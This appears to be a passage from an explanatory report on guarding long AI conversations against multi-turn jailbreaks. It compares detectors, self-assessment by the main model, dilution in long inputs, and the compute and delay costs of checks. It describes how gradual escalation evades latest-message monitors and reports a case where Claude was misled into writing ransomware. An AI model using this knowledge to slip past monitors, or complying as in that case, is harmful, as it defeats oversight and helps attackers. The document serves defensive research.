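A conversation can move toward harm in steps so small that no single message is clearly at fault. A whole-conversation check can judge the overall direction without having to pick out one message. A latest-message check that is given the full history has the same information, but it has to decide whether the newest message is acceptable.

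This is a strong argument that the full history contains evidence the other checks miss. It is less clear how well a guard can use that evidence, which seems to depend heavily on how designers build and train the guard.

### Reading messages first, then their sequence

One approach is to process each message separately and then have a second network read the results in order. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind, built at the security company Zscaler, that estimates the probability that a conversation is a jailbreak.

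In the first stage, a language model with 278 million parameters processes each message separately. It produces one list of numbers that summarises the message and another list for each token.

In the second stage, a smaller network takes the summaries in order, along with each message's position and whether the user or the assistant wrote it. It compares the summaries, so it can detect patterns such as a return to a subject that the assistant had refused to discuss. It can also use individual tokens from any message when a summary leaves out an important detail. It then combines this information into one score for the conversation.

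This saves a lot of computation. A standard model that reads the conversation as one text compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, that is 6,144², or about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. Processing the messages separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and each layer of the second network adds only about 150,000.

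The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, 49% of them jailbreaks. About half of the jailbreaks belonged to a category in which each message may look harmless alone and only the direction of the conversation reveals the intent. Some of the harmless conversations were structured like attacks, for example with questions that became steadily more complex. Without these, the detector might have learned to treat any escalation as a sign of harm.

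The test set had 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks. The detector's F1 score was 93.94, against 86.91 for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the comparison models.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% | 51.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, two of three verdicts | 37.0% | 3.2% | 52.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, any of three verdicts | 47.1% | 5.8% | 60.72 |
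| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% | 71.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 76.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 86.91 |
| Two-stage detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 93.94 |

The Llama results suggest that more text isn't enough on its own. In the full-conversation versions, Llama gave three separate verdicts, on the user's intent, the potential harm and known patterns of manipulation. When two of the three had to agree, Llama caught almost the same share of jailbreaks from the full conversation as from the latest four turns, with a similar false-positive rate. This isn't a clean comparison because the instructions also differed, but Llama clearly wasn't a good detector even with the extra history.

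Better evidence comes from versions of the two-stage detector that read the same text but combine it differently. When the researchers replaced the second network with an average of the message summaries, which doesn't depend on message order, detection fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Removing only the comparison between summaries reduced detection to 78.3%. Removing only the token look-up reduced detection only slightly, to 90.8%, but raised the false-positive rate to 5.1%.

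These results support the claim that relations between messages carry information about intent. They don't isolate the effect of order, since a network that compares messages could also respond to combinations of topics. Shuffling the messages in each conversation and scoring it again would test the effect of order more directly.

The comparison with Claude is harder to interpret. The harmless conversations in the training and test sets came largely from the same public collections, including WildChat and UltraChat. Hu and colleagues removed overlapping conversations, but the detector could still have learned what those collections typically look like. The general-purpose models didn't have this training, so the gap probably overstates the advantage of the two-stage design itself.

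A false-positive rate of 2.8% is also far above the 0.1% limit discussed earlier, and it applies to a single verdict per conversation. The researchers describe an optional mode that rescores the conversation at every turn and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. False alarms could then add up as they do in a sliding scan, though more slowly, because each score is based on mostly the same text as the one before.

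The detector reads only part of a long conversation, despite its name. It cuts each message to 256 tokens and keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 exchanges. In the 40-exchange example, it would read at most 6,144 tokens, about a tenth of the total, and nothing from before about exchange 28. When the user asks about the photograph in exchange 35, the remark about the former partner has long since dropped out of the input. The second network was trained on positions for only 24 messages, so an operator couldn't extend the range without further training.

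Most of the test conversations were too short for this to matter much. They averaged 9.3 messages and 1,962 tokens, about a thirtieth of the length of the example. The results are therefore good evidence for judging short conversations as a whole, but they provide little evidence about conversations of 60,000 tokens.

### Reasoning about where the conversation is heading

*TRACE* tests two ways of using the conversation history. The first is the adapted Llama Guard 3 described earlier, a separate guard instructed to consider where the user's requests are leading. The second, the paper's own method, trains the main model to assess the conversation before it writes each answer.

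The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, first lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, choosing from 11 types. It then writes an innocent and a harmful interpretation of the user's intent and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. In the photograph example, the innocent interpretation might be that the user is sorting old holiday pictures, and the harmful one that the user is trying to locate the former partner. Finally, the model gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

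Considering both interpretations is meant to keep a model from refusing as soon as it encounters a sensitive topic, or complying because the latest request is politely worded. If the model has to make the best case for each interpretation first, it is less likely to invent a justification for a decision it has already reached.

The training data came from 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. The researchers made a separate example for each user message, containing the conversation up to that point, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the reference assessments. They first trained Llama to imitate these assessments, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate risk scores, correctly identified signs of manipulation, and answers that matched the right action.

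The evaluation used seven automated methods of attacking a model over several turns, each with the same 120 harmful goals. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time on average. Llama Guard 3 reduced this to 55.1%, and *TRACE*'s method reduced it to 14.5%. The best competing defence, a model called STAIR that also reasons about safety before it answers, reduced it to 31.4%.

Llama Guard 3's results varied widely between attack methods. It reduced one method's success rate from 80.8% to 25.8%, but another's only from 90.8% to 89.2%. *TRACE*'s method had an advantage because its training conversations were generated with five of the seven attack methods. But it also did better than Llama Guard 3 against the two methods not used in training. Those attacks succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time against *TRACE*'s method, compared with 25.8% and 36.5% against Llama Guard 3.

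*TRACE*'s method achieved this without refusing many more harmless requests. On two sets of sensitive but harmless prompts, the defended model complied fully 93.3% of the time on average, compared with 93.0% for the undefended model and 53.1% for STAIR. But these prompts were single messages, so the result doesn't show how often the method would wrongly refuse someone late in a long conversation. A separate test on harmless conversations of several turns is somewhat reassuring, because the model flagged almost no signs of manipulation.

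It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reading the history. During attacks, the model answered normally 97% of the time at the first turn, but by the seventh turn it refused 76% of the time. A check that responds to an accumulating pattern should produce this rise in refusals, but a good check of only the latest message might produce a similar one, because the requests in an attack also tend to become more explicit.

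The method also helped when there was no conversation history. Against single-message attacks, with ten attempts for each goal, it reduced the success rate from 90.8% to 38.3%. Part of its advantage must therefore come from the training and from reasoning before answering, which could also improve a check that covers only the latest message.

### Asking the model that held the conversation

Anthropic also has the main model make the assessment, but only after it has answered. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that the company has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to the conversation. The researchers illustrate it with "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then writes a compact assessment with five parts:

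- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request;
- the kind of harm;
- a priority score for human review;
- whether Claude refused;
- a one-sentence explanation of the assessment.

The priority score and the record of a refusal help reviewers decide what to read first. A harmful request that Claude answered is usually more urgent than one it refused. The explanation can also help them find the problem in a long conversation.

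A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026), describes an example that Anthropic published. A user asks for a program, saying it is for an authorised security exercise, and then asks for additions that turn it into ransomware. Claude complies, but in its assessment it identifies the ransomware, records that it didn't refuse, and gives the conversation the highest priority. The user never sees the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

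The example shows how a conversation can drift, but the final request was suspicious enough that a good check of the latest message alone might also have flagged it.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for having the same model assess the conversation. It has already processed the text, so an assessment adds little computation, and its assessments should improve as Claude becomes more capable. The model that took part in a long technical discussion probably understands it well enough to tell where it is leading, but a small separate guard may not.

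On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also a language model, given instructions for the task, so these figures measure agreement with another automated check, not the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment detects.

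Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. If self-assessment flags 78 of those 100 flagged conversations, between 58 and 78 of them are harmful. It might also catch anywhere from none to all of the 20 harmful conversations the classifier missed, so its true detection rate could be anything from 58% to 98%.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the two kinds of check miss different things. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If the stronger classifier also determines which conversations count as harmless, some apparent false positives could be correct flags. But harm that neither check detects wouldn't appear in the figures.

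In the earlier example of a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, only about one flag in 130 would be correct at these rates. That would be unacceptable for a check that blocked answers automatically, but it is more manageable for one whose flags go into a queue that reviewers can sort by priority. According to a second Chinese article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Anthropic groups each day's flags by organisation and passes accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. A single mistaken flag therefore matters less than a repeated pattern of flags.

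The main objection is a lack of independence. Software developer O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that if a user has misled the model into helping, the same model then has to recognise that the help was harmful. The misleading text is still in its context, and it may accept the same false explanation again. A small separate guard hasn't already been persuaded to cooperate, though it may understand less.

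The objection is serious, but a separate whole-conversation guard isn't completely independent either, because it reads the same misleading text. Answering a request is also a different task from assessing it afterwards, and the ransomware example shows that Claude can fail at the first and succeed at the second. One published example can't show how often that happens, and neither can the 78% figure, which may include many conversations in which Claude had already recognised the harm and refused. The detection rate among conversations where Claude complied would be much more informative.

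Anthropic responds that it doesn't rely on self-assessment alone, and Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as an additional layer among the company's defences. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment flags conversations for later investigation but doesn't block anything, while existing real-time safeguards keep running. The company acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, particularly when a user is trying to avoid detection. If a misled model wrongly passes a conversation, another check may still catch it. O’Shei likewise expects organisations to combine self-assessment with controls that the model can't override.

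This answer is reasonable as long as the other layers fail in different cases. Layers that check only the latest message or a short window would miss the same slow drift that self-assessment is supposed to catch, so a model misled by that drift would have no effective backup.

Another reason to keep self-assessment offline is that, according to 凤凰网, it performed much worse when Anthropic tested it as a real-time block, because attackers can see from a block that a request has triggered the check. The drawback, as with any offline check, is that the user already has the answer when the check runs.

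Self-assessment can also cover only what is still in the model's context. If compaction has replaced the first 20 exchanges with a summary, the assessment after exchange 35 depends on whether that summary mentions the former partner.

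## Does reading more of the conversation improve detection

Experimental results conflict, sometimes even for the same language model. In the most direct test, Sheta and colleagues ran one detector on the same conversations several times, changing only how many messages it scored together. As that number grew, detection got steadily worse on one model but changed little on another. Researchers who used other kinds of detector found that reading the full history helped.

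### How the gradient detector works

Sheta and colleagues used an existing detector called GradSafe, which examines the main model's internals instead of using a guard's output. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For any prompt and reply, a gradient describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the likelihood of that reply. GradSafe adds "Sure" after the user's message, as the start of a compliant reply, and calculates the gradient without changing the model or generating any text.

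In a model trained to refuse harmful requests, harmful prompts produce gradients that point in much the same direction for a small set of parameters, but harmless prompts don't. GradSafe averages the gradients of some known harmful prompts to get a reference direction. A new message's score is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

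The researchers built the Context Window Scanner to score conversations. It drops the model's replies, moves a window of W user messages forward one message at a time, scores each window and takes the highest score. With W = 1, it scores each user message alone. A separate full-history version joins all the user messages and scores them once.

With a window of one message (W = 1), a sliding scan is the same as a latest-message check that runs on every message. The study therefore can't settle the dispute between the two approaches, but it does test whether either should read more at once.

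The harmful test set consisted of 537 conversations in which people tried over several messages to get a model to produce harmful content. The harmless set was a sample of 2,000 WildChat conversations with the same mix of lengths. Of these, 740 had two or three user messages, 680 were of medium length and 580 were long. Without this matching, the number of windows alone could have helped the detector separate the two groups.

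| User messages scored together | AUC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUC, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.757 | 0.565 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.563 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.555 |
| Full history | 0.738 | 0.591 |

On Llama, every increase in window length reduced the AUC. Going from one message to three lowered it by 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.064), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector caught 50.8% of the attacks when it scored single messages and 32.0% when it scored the full history.

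Longer windows didn't help in long conversations either. Among those with at least seven user messages, the AUC was 0.862 for single messages and 0.741 for the full history. Single messages also gave the best results for all six attack tactics with enough examples to compare, including one in which users concealed their purpose.

On Qwen, the detector's AUC was highest when it read the full history, but at 0.591 it was only slightly better than guessing. At a false-positive rate of 10%, where random guessing would catch 10% of attacks, the detector caught fewer from the full history (9.7%) than from single messages (14.5%).

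### Dilution

Sheta and colleagues attribute the Llama result to dilution. In a simplified picture, each message contributes an arrow of equal length. A harmful message's arrow points exactly along the reference direction, so it scores 1 on its own. If two harmless messages add arrows at right angles to the reference and to each other, the combined arrow scores 1/√3, or 0.58. With six harmless messages, the score is 1/√7, or 0.38. Real gradients don't add up message by message, but the example shows how unrelated text could lower the score even though the harmful message's contribution is still present.

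Some of the study's other results fit this explanation less well. If harmless context only added noise, subtracting its effect should have improved detection. The researchers tried three ways of doing this with three-message windows on Llama, and the AUC fell from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717. They concluded that the subtraction had removed useful information along with the harmless context.

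The Qwen result also means that the study can't support a general rule in favour of short windows. Longer windows didn't steadily weaken the scores on Qwen, even though the conversations contained the same harmless text. This doesn't refute dilution, because the detector barely worked on Qwen and may have had too little signal to dilute.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) provide stronger evidence for dilution from tests of dedicated guard models. They put short harmful or harmless passages into neutral text from Wikipedia and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the guards caught 76.0% of the harmful passages in the shortest texts and 25.1% in the longest. Their accuracy on harmless passages fell by only about one percentage point on average.

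To separate the effects of dilution and length, the researchers also filled each text with copies of the same harmful passage. Detection then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length lowers detection somewhat by itself, but the harmless text caused most of the earlier drop.

The researchers found a likely mechanism in six of the guards. When a guard reaches its verdict, it divides a fixed total of attention among everything it has read. The harmful passage's share of that attention fell by a factor of three to five from the shortest texts to the longest. When the researchers removed the filler and kept only the harmful passage, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept the same amount of random filler instead, it fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful passage stays in it, and a window of only the most recent text may leave that passage out.

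The guards caught 73.7% of harmful prompts that made up at least half of the text, but only 31.7% of those that made up less than 0.5%. A 200-token harmful passage in the 60,000-token example would be in the second group. In the longest texts, WildGuard caught 0.1% of harmful passages, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B caught 68.9%.

Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the text in chunks, with settings chosen to suit the text's length. This improved the six guards' average performance by 22% across five benchmarks, which supports the sliding scan. But in their main test, context could only hurt, because the right verdict on a passage never depended on the surrounding text, whereas in a real conversation it sometimes does.

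### Position and share of harmful text

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) varied the total length of the input and the position and share of harmful text in it. They gave three general-purpose models numbered lists of sentences, mainly from social media, and asked which sentences were hateful, offensive or toxic. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long in the main tests and up to 30,000 tokens in additional tests of two models.

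Adding harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones reduced how many of the harmful ones the models found, as expected from dilution. The models also found a smaller share of the harmful sentences in longer inputs.

In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models also generally found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last third. If guards have the same weakness, a check that includes the full history when judging the latest message would have the most trouble with that message, which comes last.

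The models best balanced finding harmful sentences with not flagging harmless ones when about a quarter of the text was harmful. The lowest share tested was 5%, twice what one exchange makes up in a 40-exchange conversation.

When Llama 3 8B read sentences one at a time, it caught 98.4% of the toxic ones, but it marked 37.5% of all sentences as toxic when only 10.8% were. When the models read whole lists, they marked about the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones. The extra context made the models miss more harmful sentences, but it could also make their flags more accurate, at least in the shorter lists.

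All three models date from 2024, have only seven or eight billion parameters, and were not built as guards. The lists were random collections of sentences, not conversations. The results are therefore more useful for deciding what an operator should test than for predicting how well a current guard would perform.

### Calibration on real traffic

The choice of harmless conversations affected the gradient detector much more than the window length did. Sheta and colleagues first compared the attacks with 183 synthetic conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about subjects such as cooking and travel. With three-message windows on Llama, the AUC was 0.984 with the synthetic conversations and 0.761 with WildChat. With the full history, the AUC fell similarly, from 0.978 to 0.738.

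The threshold transferred even less well to WildChat. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the synthetic test, where the detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of harmless conversations. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 90.9% of harmless conversations in WildChat. The full-history version's false-positive rate rose from 15.3% to 90.7%.

Real users write emotional messages, technical instructions and role-play that can resemble attacks. The synthetic conversations contained little of this, and most had only two turns, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of realism and length. The poor results can't be fully explained by longer conversations having more windows, because the full-history version produces one score per conversation and did just as badly.

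Some of the WildChat conversations contained real jailbreak attempts, which the researchers deliberately left in. A few of the apparent false positives may therefore be correct flags, but this is unlikely to explain a rate of 90.9%.

An operator can correct the threshold by setting it on real traffic, but this doesn't make the detector better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. Even the single-message version on Llama caught only about half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is 100 times the 0.1% limit discussed earlier. In the example of a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, it would catch about 51 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless ones.

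The threshold also has to suit the model. When the researchers applied the threshold from Llama's synthetic test to Qwen, the false-positive rate on WildChat ranged from 38.8% with the full history to 82.9% with single messages.

Any claim about how much of a conversation a check should read needs the same scrutiny. If an experiment finds that reading the full history helps, but all its harmless conversations are short and synthetic, the benefit may not hold for conversations with real users.

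### Harm that appears in the replies

The gradient detector failed on conversations that escalate gradually. Sheta and colleagues automatically generated 149 successful attacks of this kind, with an average of about three user messages. On Llama, the AUC was 0.502 for single messages, no better than guessing, and fell to 0.305 for three-message windows and 0.316 for the full history.

An AUC below 0.5 means the harmful conversations usually scored lower than the harmless ones. Reversing the scores wouldn't fix this, because the detector would then get the human-written attacks wrong.

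The detector reads only user messages, while the harmful content in these conversations tends to appear in the model's replies. The researchers chose this design so that the product could stop a conversation before the model answered. Because even the full-history version leaves out the replies, its failure isn't strong evidence against a check that reads the whole conversation.

The study's comparison with Llama Guard 3 has the same problem. On the human-written attacks, the guard's AUC was 0.453 with three-message windows and 0.441 with the full history. But it had to detect hidden intent from user messages alone, before any harmful reply existed. Sheta and colleagues accept that this is outside the guard's intended role and don't treat the result as a general weakness.

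In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied much longer conversations, in which one copy of a model repeatedly pressed another copy for harmful information. Across three models and two harmful requests, Llama Guard 4 labeled 85% to 100% of the first replies safe, but only 15% to 44% of the 51st replies.

As the replies got worse, a growing share of the simulated user's messages were labelled safe, so a check that read only the user's side would have found less to flag. One guard model assigned all the labels and no human reviewed them, so the exact rates are uncertain.

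This is evidence for reading replies, but not necessarily for reading the whole history. A check of the latest exchange also covers both the user's message and the model's reply, and Anthropic's researchers found that reading the two together improved detection.

### Removing the end of a conversation

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tested how early in a conversation a detector can recognise an attack that will succeed. They generated 7,525 gradually escalating attacks, kept the first six exchanges of the 2,926 that had at least six, and then removed exchanges one at a time from the end. Llama Guard 4's F1 score fell from 0.308 with all six exchanges to 0.068 with only the first two.

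The researchers removed the newest exchanges, not the oldest, so the result suggests that most of what the guard could detect was near the end. That is compatible with reading the full history, but also with checking each new exchange, because a latest-message check always has the newest message. The result therefore doesn't show that a guard needs more of the conversation.

The labels also make Llama Guard look worse than it is. Every conversation was an attack, and the task was to distinguish the 21.9% that eventually succeeded from those that failed. Correctly recognising an attack that later failed therefore counted as a mistake. Flagging every conversation would have given an F1 score of about 0.36, which is higher than Llama Guard's score with all six exchanges.

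The researchers' own detector tracks how a conversation moves from message to message. It converts each message into a list of numbers representing its content, treats each list as a point in space, and measures features such as how far the conversation travels and how long it keeps moving in one direction. Its AUC was 0.697 with six exchanges and 0.609 with two, while Llama Guard's fell from 0.575 to 0.488. This gives some support to the whole-conversation view, because the sequence of messages contained information that Llama Guard missed. But an AUC of 0.609 is too low to justify blocking users.

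Ozmen and Majumdar found that the first version of this detector achieved its near-perfect AUC of 0.991 mostly because of differences in conversation length. Failed attacks always continued to the limit of eight exchanges, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average, so the detector could tell them apart by length. Ozmen and Majumdar therefore recommend reporting results both with and without making the conversations equal in length.

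### Experiments in which more history helped

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, got a very different result on the gradient study's two models and a third, Gemma 2 9B. They used activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They averaged the activations for harmful conversations, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and measured how well the resulting direction separated harmful from harmless conversations in new data.

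Separation was best when the model had the full conversation, with each message and reply in its usual place. Giving it only the newest user message generally reduced the AUC, as did packing the full conversation into one long user message.

Packing may explain part of the conflict with the gradient study, because the packed version differed from the full conversation only in lacking boundaries between messages. The full-history version of the Context Window Scanner also joins messages into a single input and leaves out the replies, so some of the loss that looks like dilution could come from the format.

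Husieva and Alvarez measured only how well the activations separated the two groups and didn't test a working check. They also generated the harmless conversations for the experiment, so the separation could be much weaker on real traffic. A direction calculated from one attack method usually worked less well on another.

Qiu and Li (2026) found in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* that including earlier user messages improved detection even without the model's replies. Their detector converts text into a list of numbers and compares it with typical harmful and harmless examples. They tested it on 896 examples. The harmful ones were disguised requests spread over several user messages, and some of the harmless ones used harmful-sounding words for innocent purposes.

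The detector ran after every user message and flagged a conversation if any of its scores passed the threshold. Scoring all the user messages so far, instead of only the newest, raised the share of harmful conversations it caught from 93.7% to 95.8% and reduced the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged from 51.2% to 22.0%. The main benefit was fewer false alarms, which fits the argument that earlier messages can make a later one less suspicious.

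However, the test probably favoured the longer input. Qiu and Li set the threshold using complete requests, each written as a single prompt, and the accumulated messages resemble those much more than a single fragment does. A second detector that used the same lists of numbers flagged every conversation, with or without the history, so the benefit also depended on how the detector classified those numbers. Even the better false-positive rate, 22.0%, is far too high for automatic blocking.

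### What decides the result

The type of detector matters more than the amount of text it reads. A detector that combines all the messages into one score can miss a short harmful passage when the rest are harmless. One that compares messages can benefit from having more of them, and Hu and colleagues' two-stage detector became much less accurate when a simple average replaced its comparison. Even dedicated guards differ greatly in how well they handle long inputs, so an operator can't safely assume that the best window length in a study of one detector will suit another.

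Detection also depends on whether the detector reads the model's replies. Reading the latest reply might reveal harm that ten more user messages can't, because some harm appears only in the replies. An experiment that leaves out all the replies therefore tests only part of the case for reading the whole conversation.

Finally, if exchange 12 contains a passage that is harmful on its own, the dilution experiments support scanning a short window around it. But a short window can't capture harm that comes from the connection between distant messages, as with the former partner and the photograph.

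The evidence for short windows is strongest when the harmful content is all in one part of the conversation. For harm spread across several messages, the experiments that support reading more history used conversations much shorter than the 60,000-token example, so they don't show whether a guard could connect two messages more than 30,000 tokens apart.

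## What more reading costs, and how staged checks reduce it

Reading more of a conversation can improve detection, but it adds to the operator's costs every time the check runs. Most of the cost comes from rereading text the check has already covered.

### Counting the tokens

In the 40-exchange conversation, a check that runs after every exchange reads 60,000 tokens in total if it covers only the newest exchange, and 1,230,000 if it rereads the whole history. With a window of the most recent 6,000 tokens, it reads 231,000. That total is made up of 1,500, 3,000 and 4,500 tokens after the first three exchanges, before the window fills, and 6,000 after each of the other 37.

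The whole-history total is the sum of 1,500 tokens after exchange 1, 3,000 after exchange 2, and so on up to 60,000 after exchange 40. For n exchanges of t tokens each, the total is t × n(n + 1)/2. It grows with the square of the number of exchanges, so checking a conversation twice as long means reading about four times as many tokens.

| Text read after each exchange | Total after 40 exchanges | Total after 80 exchanges |
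|---|---|---|
| Newest exchange | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Sliding scan, each window scored once | 114,000 | 234,000 |
| Recent window of 6,000 tokens | 231,000 | 471,000 |
| Whole history | 1,230,000 | 4,860,000 |

The sliding scan in the table uses windows of 6,000 tokens and a stride of 3,000. It reads less than the recent window because it moves forward two exchanges at a time instead of one, but new text sometimes has to wait for its window to fill. If the operator stored no scores and restarted the scan after every exchange, the scan would read about 2.26 million tokens, more than any other method.

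The cost of reading a token depends on the size of the model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the model by about 25%. They focus on checking prompts partly because the vast majority of the tokens a model processes are input.

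### Reusing work with a KV cache

Before a model writes an answer, it processes the prompt into an internal state. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* describes this step, called prefill, as the expensive part of handling input. A KV cache stores this state. If the next request starts with the same text, the model loads the stored state and processes only the new text. Anthropic charges a fraction of the normal input price for the stored part.

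With a cache, the main model processes each token in the example once, or 60,000 in total. A guard that has no cache and rereads the whole history processes 20.5 times as many. Even if the guard needs only a twentieth of the main model's computation per token, it could do roughly as much computation overall.

A guard can keep its own cache. It then also processes only 60,000 new tokens of conversation, plus a few for its instructions at each turn. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the 1,170,000 tokens it rereads from the cache cost as much as 117,000 new ones, which brings the total to the equivalent of 177,000 new tokens.

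A check that reads only the last 6,000 tokens can cost more than a cached check of the whole conversation, because a recent window gains little from caching. The cache works only if the beginning of the text is identical, byte for byte, and a recent window starts at a different place each turn once it is full. However, the operator needs memory to hold a separate cache for each active conversation, and caches expire after a limited time.

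Alternatively, the check can use the main model's own cache, as Anthropic's self-assessment does. If the added instruction and the verdict together take 80 tokens, 40 checks add 3,200 tokens. Processing these on the large model takes about as much computation as processing 64,000 tokens on a guard a twentieth of its size. By this rough estimate, asking the main model takes about as much computation as running a small guard with its own cache. The operator also doesn't need memory for a second cache, and gets the judgement of a more capable model.

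Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that a similar method, which adds an instruction and then reads a score from the model's internal state, takes 3% as much computation as the main model. The estimate is heuristic because the details of Anthropic's models are confidential. A check that also writes a verdict would take more computation.

Long verdicts can cancel much of the saving from caching. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a verifier that checks whether an AI agent is following a set procedure and advises the agent on how to correct mistakes. Between 85.8% and 88.1% of the verifier's input came from the cache, but it wrote about 2,200 to 2,500 tokens per run, and this output made up an estimated 67.5% to 71.0% of its cost.

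### When the user has to wait

The computing time a check uses and the delay it causes are separate problems. An offline check can use an hour of computing time without delaying anyone, while a small inline check can hold up every answer.

If a check on the user's message runs before the main model starts, the user waits for both. The two can also run at the same time. A check that takes half a second then adds no delay if the model needs a second to produce its first word. The operator wastes some computation when the check blocks a request the model has already begun to answer, but this loss is small if few requests are harmful.

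The delay from checking a reply is harder to hide. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, notes in an analysis made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA that a product may have to hold back generated text until the check has read it. Suppose a reply takes 20 seconds to write and checking the finished reply takes half a second. A product that shows text as the model writes it might display the first words after one second. If the product waits for the check instead, the user sees nothing for 20.5 seconds, even though the check uses very little computation.

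Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* documents this problem in Guardrails, the internet company's safety service for AI applications, which uses Llama Guard 3. A developer who wants replies delivered piece by piece has to choose between two versions of the service. One checks the whole reply before delivering it all at once, which makes the product slower. The other delivers the reply as it arrives and logs the guard's verdict, but can't block anything.

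A check that scores each token while the model writes avoids the long wait, but it can slow down the writing. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, compared three such checks on a graphics card serving one user at a time, using a small main model with 0.6 billion parameters. The first check was a separate guard model of the same size. The second was a probe, a small classifier that reads numbers the main model already computes. The third was the researchers' own method, ToRA, which adds a lightly modified copy of the main model's upper layers that uses the main model's KV cache.

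| Check | Added time per token | Unsafe replies caught at 5% false alarms | At 1% false alarms | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard | 84–89% | 84.7% | 61.0% | about 2,050 MiB |
| Probe | 1–2% | 71.8% | 48.5% | about 6 MiB |
| ToRA | 3–4% | 83.6% | 59.5% | about 9 MiB |

ToRA was nearly as accurate as the separate guard and added only slightly more delay than the probe. It was fast because a chip that serves one user spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Once it has fetched them, it can do a second set of calculations in little extra time. A data centre that serves many users at once has less idle capacity, so ToRA could save less time there. The separate guard would also add proportionally less delay to a much larger main model, since a guard is usually only a fraction of that model's size.

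### Many windows at once

Cloudflare puts the typical delay at about 500 milliseconds per request. Longer requests can take more time, though not in proportion to their length. The service splits long prompts and replies into chunks and sends each to the guard separately, which can add delay.

If one window takes half a second, the 29 windows of the earlier sliding scan take 14.5 seconds in sequence. Run in parallel, they could take half a second with the same total computation. This requires enough free capacity, which an operator with many users may not have.

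A parallel scan also has to wait for its slowest window. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 models as checks on whether a coding agent's next action would break a rule. For 19 of them, the 95th-percentile delay was below three seconds, so at most one check in 20 took longer than that. That is fast enough for a single check, but the chance of at least one slow response grows with the number of windows, just as it does for false alarms. If each of 29 windows independently has a 5% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 77%. The real figure should be lower, because slow responses probably cluster when servers are busy. Even so, the average delay for one check can be a poor guide to the delay for a full scan.

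The guard may also fail to respond. Cloudflare then blocks the request if the operator has set at least one category of harm to "block". If none is set to "block" but at least one is set to "flag", the request goes ahead unchecked, because Cloudflare prioritizes keeping the product available.

When the guard fails, block mode causes an outage for users, while flag mode lets unchecked text into the history. Splitting a conversation into more windows makes these failures more frequent, since each window is another request that could fail.

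### Cheap checks first

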